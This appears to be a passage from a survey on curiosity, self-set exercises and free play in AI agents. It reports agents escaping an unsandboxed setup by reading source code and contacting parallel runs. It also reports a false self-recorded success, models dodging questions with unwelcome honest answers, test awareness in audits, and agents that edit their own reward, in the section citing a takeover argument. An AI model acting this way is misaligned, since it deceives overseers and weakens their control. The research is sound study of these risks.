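- The risk must be limited. Developers might cap the robot's strength and keep it away from the stove. They have to consider how severe and reversible an injury would be, who is exposed, and whether small harms could add up, as well as how likely an accident is.
- The risk must be justified. An owner's consent isn't enough if the danger falls mainly on a cleaner who had no say. People may also accept a risk only because they lack information or alternatives.
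- The assessment must be modifiable. If the robot learns to open latches, someone has to be able to reconsider whether it should share a house with a medicine cabinet.

To meet these requirements, Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in four stages. Developers first make the robot reliable and ensure that its appearance doesn't suggest abilities it lacks. A group of experts then decides where it may work and under what conditions. Next, an organisation such as a museum or hospital tries it out under supervision, gradually widening its freedom and recording which learned behaviours are acceptable. In the last stage, people may have the robot at home, where it can learn only within the limits set during the trial. They compare this stage to the rules for keeping pets, with licences for some species and a public agency that removes dangerous animals.

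The impossibility argument is stronger than the proposal needs. Because people disagree about values, no robot will satisfy everyone in every situation, but people might agree on everything that matters about moving boxes in an empty warehouse. The proposal would still hold, because it requires only that some risk remain.

A more serious objection is that the framework still faces the same difficulties. If nobody has clear authority to choose a robot's values, it isn't obvious who has the authority to declare its risks acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues want the affected groups to take part, but they leave open who would oversee the stages. Likewise, to confine a robot's learning to permitted behaviours, developers must describe those behaviours to a machine. This may be easier than conveying values when the limit is a maximum speed or a locked room, but it is hardly easier when the limit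 is "don't upset the patients".

The comparison with animals also has a weakness. People can anticipate what a dog will do because its body and abilities are familiar and change slowly. A robot that keeps learning after its trial may acquire a skill none of its supervisors have seen, and a software update could give thousands of robots the same skill overnight. The framework allows for reassessment, but it doesn't specify which new skills should trigger one or how much residual risk is too much. Van Lier and colleagues also leave open how it would apply to systems with little or no physical body, such as those built on language models.

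## Letting a language model set its own exercises

The agents described so far mostly chose among movements, places or goals that researchers had laid out. A language model can write new exercises in words or computer code, so it never has to run out. But most of what it could write would be trivial, impossible or only slightly different from something it has already done, so developers need a way to steer it.

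### Asking a model what people would find interesting

An agent rewarded for learning progress can waste time on things that are learnable but useless, such as made-up telephone numbers. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that endlessly finds new ways to lay out silverware. They doubt that any formula can define what is interesting, so they ask a language model, whose training text includes a lot of writing about what interests and bores people.

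They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They counted 15 tasks as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 repetitive tasks, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. The language model GPT-3 read a list of what the agent could already do and marked which other tasks were interesting. The program then cut the weight of the rest to a thousandth. The table shows how many tasks the agent learned to complete at least 20 per cent of the time.

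| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 14 | 82 |

GPT-3 did almost as well as a judge that already had the right answers. However, most of the boring tasks were repeats, so the experiment mainly shows that a language model can recognise repetition. It is weaker evidence that the model can identify which new skills are worth having.

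*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed list with tasks that a language model invents. The model reads a few similar tasks from an archive of successes and failures, then describes a new task for a simulated robot and writes the code for the robot's surroundings, the reward and a test of success. A second check compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting. Otherwise, a robot trains on it, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.

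In one run, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check rejected one. After a robot failed an obstacle course, the model wrote another with fewer obstacles. The tasks became significantly less varied when the researchers removed the archive or stopped asking for interesting tasks. The test of success is the weak point, because 50 people who judged the robots' attempts agreed with the program only 72.7 per cent of the time, and a wrong verdict gives the model false information for choosing the next task. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task, so the experiment doesn't show that the curriculum produces a versatile learner.

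### One training cycle of Absolute Zero

In these two systems, the language model sets exercises for another agent. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have one language model write programming puzzles and learn from solving them. Every puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce the output, or write the program from examples. A training cycle works like this:

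1. The system shows the model some of its earlier puzzles and asks for a different one. At the very start, the only example is a function that returns its input unchanged.
2. Python runs the new program twice. The system discards the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, Python's output becomes the correct answer.
3. The model tries to solve the puzzle several times. If its success rate is s, it earns 1 − s for having proposed the puzzle, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.
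4. It also earns 1 for each correct solution, and loses 0.5 for a wrong answer or 1 for a badly formatted one.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights using both rewards, and the puzzle stays in the collection.

For example, the model might propose a program that adds up the three smallest numbers in a list, with the input 5, 2, 9, 1. Python returns 8. If the model then predicts 8 in two of eight attempts, it earns 0.75 for the proposal.

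A model with 7 billion weights, already specialised in code, improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests. The best earlier model in the comparison had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people and scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only programming puzzles. The overall gain was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

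The reward for proposing good puzzles contributed surprisingly little. In tests on a general model with 7 billion weights, the full method scored 46.8, compared with 45.4 without any training for the proposer role. The score was 43.8 when the model proposed puzzles without seeing earlier ones, and 43.3 when it practised only predicting outputs. Variety seems to have mattered more than finding exactly the right difficulty.

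### Practising without an answer key

Python can't check the answer to a mathematics question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a vote instead. They make two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, and p is the share of the ten answers that match it. The Challenger's reward is:

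r = 1 − 2|p − ½| − repetition penalty, or 0 if this is negative

In each round, the Challenger first trains for five steps while the Solver stays fixed. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these for 15 steps, earning a reward of 1 each time it gives the majority answer.

After three rounds, a model with 4 billion weights had gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on general reasoning. With questions from an untrained Challenger, it gained about 2.4 points in mathematics, so learning to set questions seems to have helped more here than in Absolute Zero. A model that practised this way before training on human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on the labelled problems.

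### What each difficulty reward selects

The two formulas favour different exercises. This table leaves out the repetition penalty.

| Success rate (s or p) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for puzzles the model can barely solve, while R-Zero gives it for questions on which half the Solver's answers agree. Huang and colleagues justify R-Zero's target of one half by the variance of a right-or-wrong score, which sets a lower bound on how much the Solver has left to learn from a question. If the Solver answers correctly with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is ½ but only 0.11 when p is 1/8.

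In practice, Absolute Zero's preference is less extreme than the table suggests, because the system estimates the success rate from a few attempts. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a puzzle whose true success rate is q. The average reward is then:

(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸

The second term is the chance that all eight attempts fail, in which case the reward is 0 instead of 1. For a puzzle with a true success rate of 1/8, this happens about a third of the time, so the average reward is 0.53, hardly more than the 0.50 for a puzzle with a rate of 1/2. The average reward is highest, at 0.65, for puzzles with a true rate of about 26 per cent.

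Absolute Zero therefore pushes the model towards exercises it usually fails, which challenges it but gives it fewer successes to learn from. R-Zero keeps the exercises closer to the Solver's current level. Comparing the two systems' scores can't show which reward builds more skill, because the systems also differ in their subjects and in how they check answers.

R-Zero's p also measures how often the Solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct. It can't be 0, since at least one of the ten answers always matches the most common one. If five answers make the same mistake and the other five are all different, the question earns the full reward and the Solver trains on the mistake. A vague question with two equally natural readings could earn the same full reward as a hard one.

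Absolute Zero avoids that problem but can reward the model for proposing puzzles that teach it nothing. For example, a program might scramble its input so thoroughly that the model can only guess which of four numbers will come out. The program always gives the same output for a given input, so it passes the check. The model guesses right a quarter of the time and keeps earning almost the maximum average reward for proposing such puzzles, but like the agent that watched coin tosses, it never improves. A reward for learning progress, like the one MAGELLAN estimates, would stay close to zero.

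### Extensions to other kinds of work

Researchers have since extended self-set exercises beyond short puzzles. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and reports that they match or beat strong agents trained with supervision. *LongZero* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning over long texts. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that turns the proposer's idea into a picture, so a model can practise on images without anyone supplying them.

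*SWE-growth* (2026) uses a second model as a teacher to help train a student model to repair software. Of 688 repair tasks, the trained student solved 20 that neither the teacher nor the untrained student had solved. Some of these may have been luck, since a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. With a weaker teacher, which solved 192 tasks, the student improved from 195 to 208. The gain is small, but it suggests that a student can learn from a teacher that is no better than itself overall.

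### When the exercises stop helping

R-Zero's improvement doesn't last. The model with 4 billion weights got worse after the third round, and one with 0.6 billion got worse after the first. The questions had become harder, as intended. A fixed copy of the Solver answered 59 per cent of the first round's questions correctly but only 47 per cent of the third round's. Over the same period, the share of majority answers that were correct, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

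Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. In a separate check with another judge, the smallest model began to decline when 71 per cent of its majority answers were right, while the largest kept improving until only 49 per cent of its were. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model also loses variety when it trains only on its own output.

The repetition penalty should prevent this. If 32 of the 128 questions in a batch have similar wording, each loses 0.25 from its reward. Without the penalty, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. But the penalty compares only wording, and only within one batch, so it can miss that a question about two trains meeting and another about two ships meeting need the same equation. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this the "Diversity Illusion" and treats it as a key cause of collapse. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*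 (2026) describes it as surface variation that hides repeated meaning. According to *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), stagnation begins early in training like R-Zero's, at about the time the Solver stops improving.

Checking the exercises may matter more than choosing the right reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the output of programs the models had written. They ran the training with and without a check like Absolute Zero's, and they rewarded answers either for matching the true output or for agreeing with the model's other answers. For the agreement reward, the model answered 16 times, and an answer that appeared k times earned k/16. They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every program has exactly one output.

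| Reward for solving | Check on programs | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |

Rewarding agreement can favour correct answers. If six of the 16 answers are right and the ten wrong ones all differ, each right answer earns 0.375 and each wrong one about 0.06. But a model that answers "0" to everything earns the full reward every time. Without the check, training soon reached a similar state, with almost perfect agreement and almost no correct answers.

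The reward for true outputs failed for a different reason. After the check was turned off, the collection filled with programs whose output could vary from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn. The tiny language doesn't allow such programs, and accuracy there stayed near its starting level.

When Pu and colleagues let through just 5 per cent of the programs that failed the check, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test questions held up until they let through a much larger share, so a developer who watches only test scores will notice the problem late.

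Many subjects have no equivalent of running a program twice. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that difficulty is poorly defined in open-ended subjects, and that proposers tend to produce tidy, familiar tasks and too few of the rarer, more demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors.

### Rewarding surprising answers

Developers can also keep human-made exercises and reward the model for answering them in unfamiliar ways. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, measure how surprising an answer is to the model that wrote it:

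B = −(1/T) × the sum of log π(token) over all T tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and π is the probability the model gave it. If every token has a probability of 90 per cent, B is 0.11, and at 70 per cent it is 0.36. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and the bonus can't exceed 0.5.

| Answer | Confident (90%) | Unsure (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 1.36 |
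| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.64 |

The model gets the highest reward for an unfamiliar line of reasoning that works and the largest penalty for a confident mistake. Gibberish is very surprising, but the cap keeps its reward at or below −0.5.

The bonus raised the average on four mathematics tests from 48.2 to 50.6, but only when Dai and colleagues removed it partway through training. When they kept its weight constant, the average stayed at 48.2. In ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, which they call calibration collapse. With the bonus, it remained less confident when it was wrong. They also tried a count bonus, but most of the model's reasoning fell into the same few categories, so the counts hardly distinguished one answer from another.

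### Whether any of this is curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore by chance and not out of curiosity. The group includes Schmidhuber, who first proposed rewarding learning progress. They would reserve the word for systems that meet these requirements:

- The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
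- Its predictions improve during an episode because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
- It keeps the improvement after the text it has been reading is gone.
- For open-ended curiosity, it also chooses what to investigate.

An agent studying a new material illustrates the difference between exploring by chance and exploring out of curiosity. An agent that explores by chance thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious agent works out which experiment would best separate its hypotheses, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next one.

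Dai and colleagues' bonus fails the first requirement because it measures how improbable the model's own words are under the model's predictions. Voyager, an agent, stores programs for skills it has learned but never scores a prediction. The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve do impressive research, but people set the problem. WorldLLM comes closer because it keeps hypotheses about its environment in plain language, revises them after each observation, and acts where its predictions are likely to fail. Amayuelas and colleagues know of no system that meets all five requirements.

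Absolute Zero comes fairly close during training. It picks its own puzzles, predicts what Python will return, and stores what it learns from the result in its weights. But it picks puzzles for their difficulty rather than for what it expects to learn from them, and it stops learning when training ends.

Amayuelas and colleagues discuss three objections to their view. The first is that a language model learns within a conversation, since its predictions improve as it reads more. They accept that this could meet the first two requirements, but the model doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and it loses the improvement when the text is cleared. The second is that agents with tools already interact with the world. They answer that interaction isn't enough, citing a 2026 study by Leon Engländer and colleagues in which agents discovered useful information but failed to act on it. The third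 is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. But it normally does so between episodes, so the agent can't use the change to decide what to look at next.

The requirement to retain what was learned seems too strict. Someone who looks up an answer and forgets it by morning was still curious when they looked it up. The definition would also exclude an agent with a simple count bonus, which engineers have long called curious. To that extent the dispute is about the word "curious" and doesn't affect Dai and colleagues' gain in mathematics. The distinction still matters to a developer who wants an agent to design good experiments, because varied answers are not evidence that it can.

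### Curiosity without changing the weights

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested the first of these replies more directly. They took a frozen model that predicts what will happen next from the observations so far, and trained a separate policy to collect observations that improve those predictions. Ideally, the policy would earn exactly the information each observation gives about the environment's hidden rules. Rewarding surprise doesn't achieve this:

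average surprise = information about the rules + randomness that remains once the rules are known

Each toss of a fair coin that the model already understands gives 0 bits of information and 1 bit of randomness, so the policy would keep tossing it.

Their alternative reward measures how much a given observation improves the model's predictions of everything that follows. Old coin tosses don't help predict new ones, so the model gets no reward for observing them. But seeing a robot at square 12 of a corridor helps the model predict that it will be at square 13 next, so the model is rewarded even if it learns nothing about how the robot works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward based on a finite number of the model's predictions can avoid such errors in every environment.

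The difficulty disappears if earlier actions don't affect the results of later ones, as when a scientist picks from a list of separate experiments. In that case, the reward approaches the true information gain as observations accumulate, and the policies in the paper's experiments learned to explore optimally. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that edits files or walks through a house, because each step changes the agent's situation.

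Amayuelas and colleagues propose behavioural tests for models whose workings are hard to inspect. An experimenter would ask the agent to predict results before acting, then check whether its errors on new cases fall after it makes some observations. She would also offer it two equally useful actions, one more informative than the other, and see whether it prefers the informative one only while it has an intrinsic reward. She would then clear its current text but keep its notes, and later clear both. If the agent has retained what it learned, its predictions should stay accurate after the first clearing and get worse after the second. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that a model's curiosity is undemonstrated until someone has run such tests on it, though the model may still be curious.

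## What language-model agents do when no task is set

The most direct way to find out what interests an agent is to give it no task and watch what it does. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) did this at MIT with thirteen agents, for thirty hours each, in *Is this machine playing?* They also tested what the agents had learned, so an assessor can copy their method.

### Thirteen agents on an island

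Each agent, called Eko, ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 inside the company's coding assistant. It controlled a body on a simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The tallest platform was called the Spire. The agent perceived the island only as a list of objects with their positions, shapes and colours. It could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects. The island had no score and no way to win.

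The researchers opened each session with the word "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, a program asked it to go on doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the researchers cleared the agent's current text and returned the island to its original state. The agent's weights never changed, so it kept only its files, which held a diary of events, a record of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it had written.

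The agents had guidance even though they had no task. A persona file described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The template for the knowledge file asked for hypotheses and for what would confirm or refute them, which may have encouraged experiments. The hourly resets also kept the agents busy. In earlier trials without resets, agents often fell into idle loops after a few hours.

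### What recurred and what diverged

The agents stacked cubes, climbed platforms, laid out patterns on the ground, made up sports and tested the island's physics. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten blocks. After it accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it built a stone heart as a memorial. Some agents also rested, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

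Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four marks of play: the agents invented unnecessary rules, returned to old activities in new forms, pretended that objects were something else, and held their goals lightly. Agent 10 recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten perfect cycles, and built a monument to the feat. It then tried fifty cycles, and its program reported fifty successes in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent worked out that it had been grabbing the blocks before they left its reach, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. By then the false record had already gone into its memory, so relying on an agent's diary can be misleading.

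All thirteen agents started from the same position with the same files, but what they did varied widely. Eight reached the top of the Spire, one in its second hour and another in its thirtieth. Four built a tower of ten or more blocks.

Agent 12 spent most of its run drawing with the cubes and the ring, and never went onto a raised platform. It made a new figure nearly every hour, including a butterfly, an anchor, a sailboat and a clock. At the start of a session, it would look through its list of past shapes and choose one that wasn't there. It also wrote a program to lay out a Christmas tree.

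Agent 12's notes suggest that this came from a false belief about climbing rather than a strong interest in drawing. The agent had recorded as "verified" that jumping lifted it only about two centimetres and was "useless for climbing real obstacles", and had advised itself not to waste time on climbing. The other twelve agents all found that jumping and walking together would get them onto a platform. Agent 12's belief kept it from trying this, which would have corrected the belief, and the note came back at the start of every session.

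### Comparing the agents with fresh copies

To find out what the agents had learned, Cloos and colleagues gave each one four goals, with an hour on a fresh island per goal. They gave the same goals to thirteen new agents whose memory files contained only the original templates.

| Goal | After 30 hours | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 did (best: 16 towers) | 2 of 13 did (best: 6 towers) |
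| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 10 of 13 did | Fewer than half did |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the first row would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two towers. To build a third, an agent has to make more cubes by throwing the rock hard, which nearly all the experienced agents had discovered.

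Experience didn't help the agents build taller towers, perhaps because an hour is long enough to learn how to stack blocks. Two of the experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than any fresh copy.

The comparison shows that the agents learned from thirty hours of doing what they liked, but not that they learned more than they would have from assigned practice. Testing that would require a third group that spent the same thirty hours on exercises.

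### Editing what an agent remembers

The agents' memory was plain text, so the researchers could delete every mention of one idea and test an agent again. They did this with three agents, and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal.

Agent 2 had learned to make cubes with the rock. Without those notes, it built two towers instead of six, but its scores on the other three goals didn't change. That is good evidence that the notes caused the skill, since a general loss of ability would have lowered the other scores too.

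Agent 7 falsely believed that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them instead. After the researchers deleted this belief, the agent's tallest tower became significantly taller.

Agent 1 had found that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher. The researchers hadn't known that their island allowed this, because an AI model had added the rule while writing the simulator's code. Without the notes, agent 1 took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But it put more objects on the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable. So a higher score after a note is deleted doesn't prove that the note was false. A true note may have led the agent to use a technique where it didn't suit the job.

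Such errors could last a long time. The agents rarely deleted anything from their files, which grew steadily, although the template included an instruction to rewrite a belief as soon as they had disproved it. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share their notes, since the false beliefs differed from agent to agent and some agents recorded none. With shared notes, for example, Agent 12 might have read eight accounts of how to climb the Spire.

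### Removing the persona and changing the model

An agent that has been told it is curious and easily bored may only be acting the part, so the researchers ran five more agents without the persona file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The persona alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the behaviour, though five agents are too few to rule out a modest effect. These agents also kept the memory templates, which prompted them for hypotheses.

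Changing the model made far more difference. Five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the full persona but did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. But each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, so some of the difference may come from that software.

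### A procedure for assessors

An assessor could turn the study into a procedure for almost any agent that keeps written notes:

1. Log what the agent does, using the record of the world and not only the agent's diary, and add up the time it spends on each activity. The effective number of subjects then measures its breadth. An agent that spent 25 of 30 hours on patterns and one hour on each of five other activities would score 1.4.
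2. Run several copies from the same starting point. Behaviour that appears in all of them probably comes from the model or the setting, while behaviour that appears in one comes from chance and from what that copy wrote down.
3. Give the agent and a fresh copy the same goals, including some that the agent never practised.
4. Delete one belief at a time, and retest the agent on goals that depend on the belief and goals that don't.
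5. Remove the persona, then change the model and the surroundings separately.

The MIT study's log needs to be read with some care because Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the activities from the transcripts. The model was therefore classifying its own behaviour, partly from its own descriptions. Records of each agent's location provided an independent check and confirmed that agent 12 never climbed.

The procedure could also help show what agent 12 was interested in. Cloos and colleagues didn't edit its notes, but someone could delete its claims about jumping and give it another thirty free hours. If it kept drawing after it had learned to climb, that would suggest it preferred drawing. If it started climbing, it had probably been drawing because it thought there was little else it could do. A counsellor faces the same problem with children who rule out a career early because they think it isn't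 for people like them.

### Agents with other surroundings

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents much less to work with. They could keep notes and send messages to a human operator, but they had no world to act in and couldn't run programs. The prompt told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten rounds, and sorted the runs into three patterns:

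- In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One designed a search algorithm based on ants that leave a warning scent.
- In four, it ran experiments on itself, such as predicting its own next action and then checking the prediction.
- In seven, it philosophised about its own nature.

All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Grok 4 produced one of each. Szeider set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, between 0 and 0.2. Models tend to repeat themselves at such low settings, so three runs of one model are closer to one run than to three independent ones, which makes their consistency less impressive. The operator's answers may also have encouraged some agents in what they were doing. Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training data, not to self-awareness.

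What an agent does with free time can depend as much on its tools as on the model. For part of *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to write about anything they liked. Of the 400 essays, 84 per cent were contemplative, and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The researchers then gave the same models free time with web search and a computer to run programs on. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Judged by the essays alone, these models would have seemed much more alike and much more philosophical.

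Weaker models need more prompting. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, told an agent with only 4 billion weights to invent its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in training data. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often reread the same ones. It sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task and set itself the same one in the next run. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt told it to store each task with the action it took and the outcome. Some repetition that looks like fixation may therefore result from poor record-keeping.

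### Which tasks models choose

A choice between two tasks is easier to measure than what an agent does with free time. Wang and colleagues made their 20 models choose one of two tasks and then start work on it, so that the choice had consequences. In one test, a model chose between a job and a version twice as long. Models picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when the amount of text was the same. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. *Social Priors* (2026) calls it the largest preference known from this kind of research.

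In another test, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If one option is rated d points above another, the chance that a model picks it is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A question lost about 310 points if the asker probably wouldn't want to hear the honest answer. By the formula, it would lose to an otherwise similar question about 86 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, since a model that avoids such questions never has to flatter anyone.

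The models' favourites were "leisure questions", which the researchers made by working out what questions would have prompted the models' free writing. Nearly every model preferred these to real questions from Quora. But the models also preferred well-written questions in general, so some of the attraction may lie in the artificial questions' polished wording rather than their subjects.

Developers run similar tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the model's choices among 3,640 realistic tasks. Its favourites included reasoning about AI alignment and introspection, mathematical problems with a deadline, and urgent requests for help. It also preferred inventing things to reproducing existing knowledge. It ranked tasks involving sabotage, harassment and manipulation lowest, as did every earlier Claude model tested. Other preferences changed between versions,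 such as Claude Mythos 5's liking for constructing languages, which its successor didn't share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare assessment of the next version, which Anthropic released in November.

### Interest, character or prompt

Some of these choices reflect the layout of the options rather than a preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which studied choices between short-term and long-term rewards, points out that a model is reacting only to the layout if its answer changes when the options swap places. Several of Wang and colleagues' models strongly favoured one position. The researchers estimated this bias and removed it from their ratings. *Social Priors* describes the simpler safeguard of running every pair in both orders.

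A model may also choose differently because it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and acted on this. The company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. Wang and colleagues think their tests are less vulnerable, because it isn't obvious which answer an examiner would want. That is a fair defence when the choice is between sorting words and writing metaphors, but it is weaker when one of the tasks is a harassment campaign, since the preferred answer is then easier to guess.

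The preferences that survive these checks seem to come mostly from trained character. Developers deliberately train models to avoid harmful tasks, but nobody seems to have trained them to dislike alphabetical sorting. Wang and colleagues call such preferences emergent because no training objective explains them. But the models learned from text by people who find sorting dull, so imitation is an obvious possible explanation. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no access to models that had been trained on the text but hadn't yet gone through the later stages of training.

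Asking the models doesn't help much either. Claude Mythos 5.1 added in 94 per cent of its interview answers about its own situation that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic doubts that this caveat reflects advanced self-awareness and suggests the model may have picked it up from training data that discusses the problem.

A trained character differs from an individual interest, in which a learner keeps returning to a subject partly because of what she already knows about it. A model's dislike of tedium is present at the start of every conversation and doesn't depend on anything that copy of the model has done. The agents on the island came closer to having interests, since they returned to their own projects, built on earlier versions and became better at some of them. But those projects lasted thirty hours at most, while people's interests can stay fairly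 stable for decades. The projects also depended on a few text files, so a supervisor could probably have ended one in a minute by deleting the right paragraphs.

### Self-direction and instructions

Cloos and colleagues warn that an agent's self-direction "can be in tension with instruction following" and could weaken the oversight that keeps agents under control. They recommend developing play alongside existing safety methods, and only in closed worlds where everything is recorded. They think an agent should be like a child who plays when the setting allows it and follows instructions strictly when it doesn't. Notes that build up over time can also make an agent less safe, and detecting this takes separate tests.

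The researchers had reason to insist on closed worlds. In early runs without a sandbox, some agents read their island's source code, and others found parallel runs and began interacting with them. Some worked out from nearby folder names that they were in an experiment and started taking notes on what it was testing.

One of the fresh copies shows why the tension will be hard to remove. Its goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. It built two, reported that this was the maximum with twelve cubes, and went off to explore. While trying out the rock, it noticed a new cube, threw the rock harder to see if more would appear, and went on to build at least five towers. It did better at its task because it had left it to explore. But in a warehouse, an agent with the same habit would finish its deliveries and then start throwing things to see what happened.

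## Whether a reward for curiosity becomes a goal

The agents on the island explored although nobody had rewarded them for it. An agent that did train on a curiosity reward may explore because it has a habit of trying new things, because it wants to find things out, or because it wants the reward itself. Agents with these different motives can look the same in training and behave very differently afterwards.

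### How a reward shapes an agent

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that people misread what a reward does. They picture a prize that the agent wants, but in many training methods the reward is only a number that sets how strongly the program reinforces whatever the agent has just done. The simplest method of this kind changes the agent's weights after each action by:

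change in θ = α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*, *r* is the reward, and *α* sets the learning speed.

Suppose a single adjustable number sets the chance that a robot chooses a new room over a familiar one, and that chance starts at 50 per cent. Only the new room earns a curiosity reward, of 1. If the learning rate α is 1, three visits to new rooms raise the chance of choosing one to 62, then 71, then 76 per cent. The developers then switch the reward off. Since the reward r is now 0, the number stops changing, and the robot goes on choosing new rooms 76 per cent of the time. Its policy contains no record of the reward, so the robot can hardly be said to want the reward. It has a habit, which would weaken only through other training, such as a task reward in the familiar room.

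Turner's argument fits less well for agents that plan, because they may learn to predict rewards and choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Such an agent does pursue reward, and it stops exploring once it learns that the bonus has gone. Ajeya Cotra (2022) gave another reason to expect capable agents to pursue reward, in *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*. Human graders make mistakes, so an agent that works out what they will reward scores higher than one that does what they meant, and training favours the higher score. On Turner's account, though, training reinforces only what an agent has tried, so it won't teach an agent to tamper with its reward unless the agent has already done so.

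The gap between reward and goal appears in experiments. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the far end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the general reason in *The technical alignment problem* (2026). Many sets of values fit the same history of rewards and differ only in situations the agent hasn't met. For example, a history of penalties for lying fits both an agent that dislikes lying and one that dislikes getting caught.

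At least three goals would fit a history of curiosity rewards:

| What the agent pursues | The reward stops | It finds a useless novelty | It can edit its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | Stops exploring | Investigates only if paid | Edits it |
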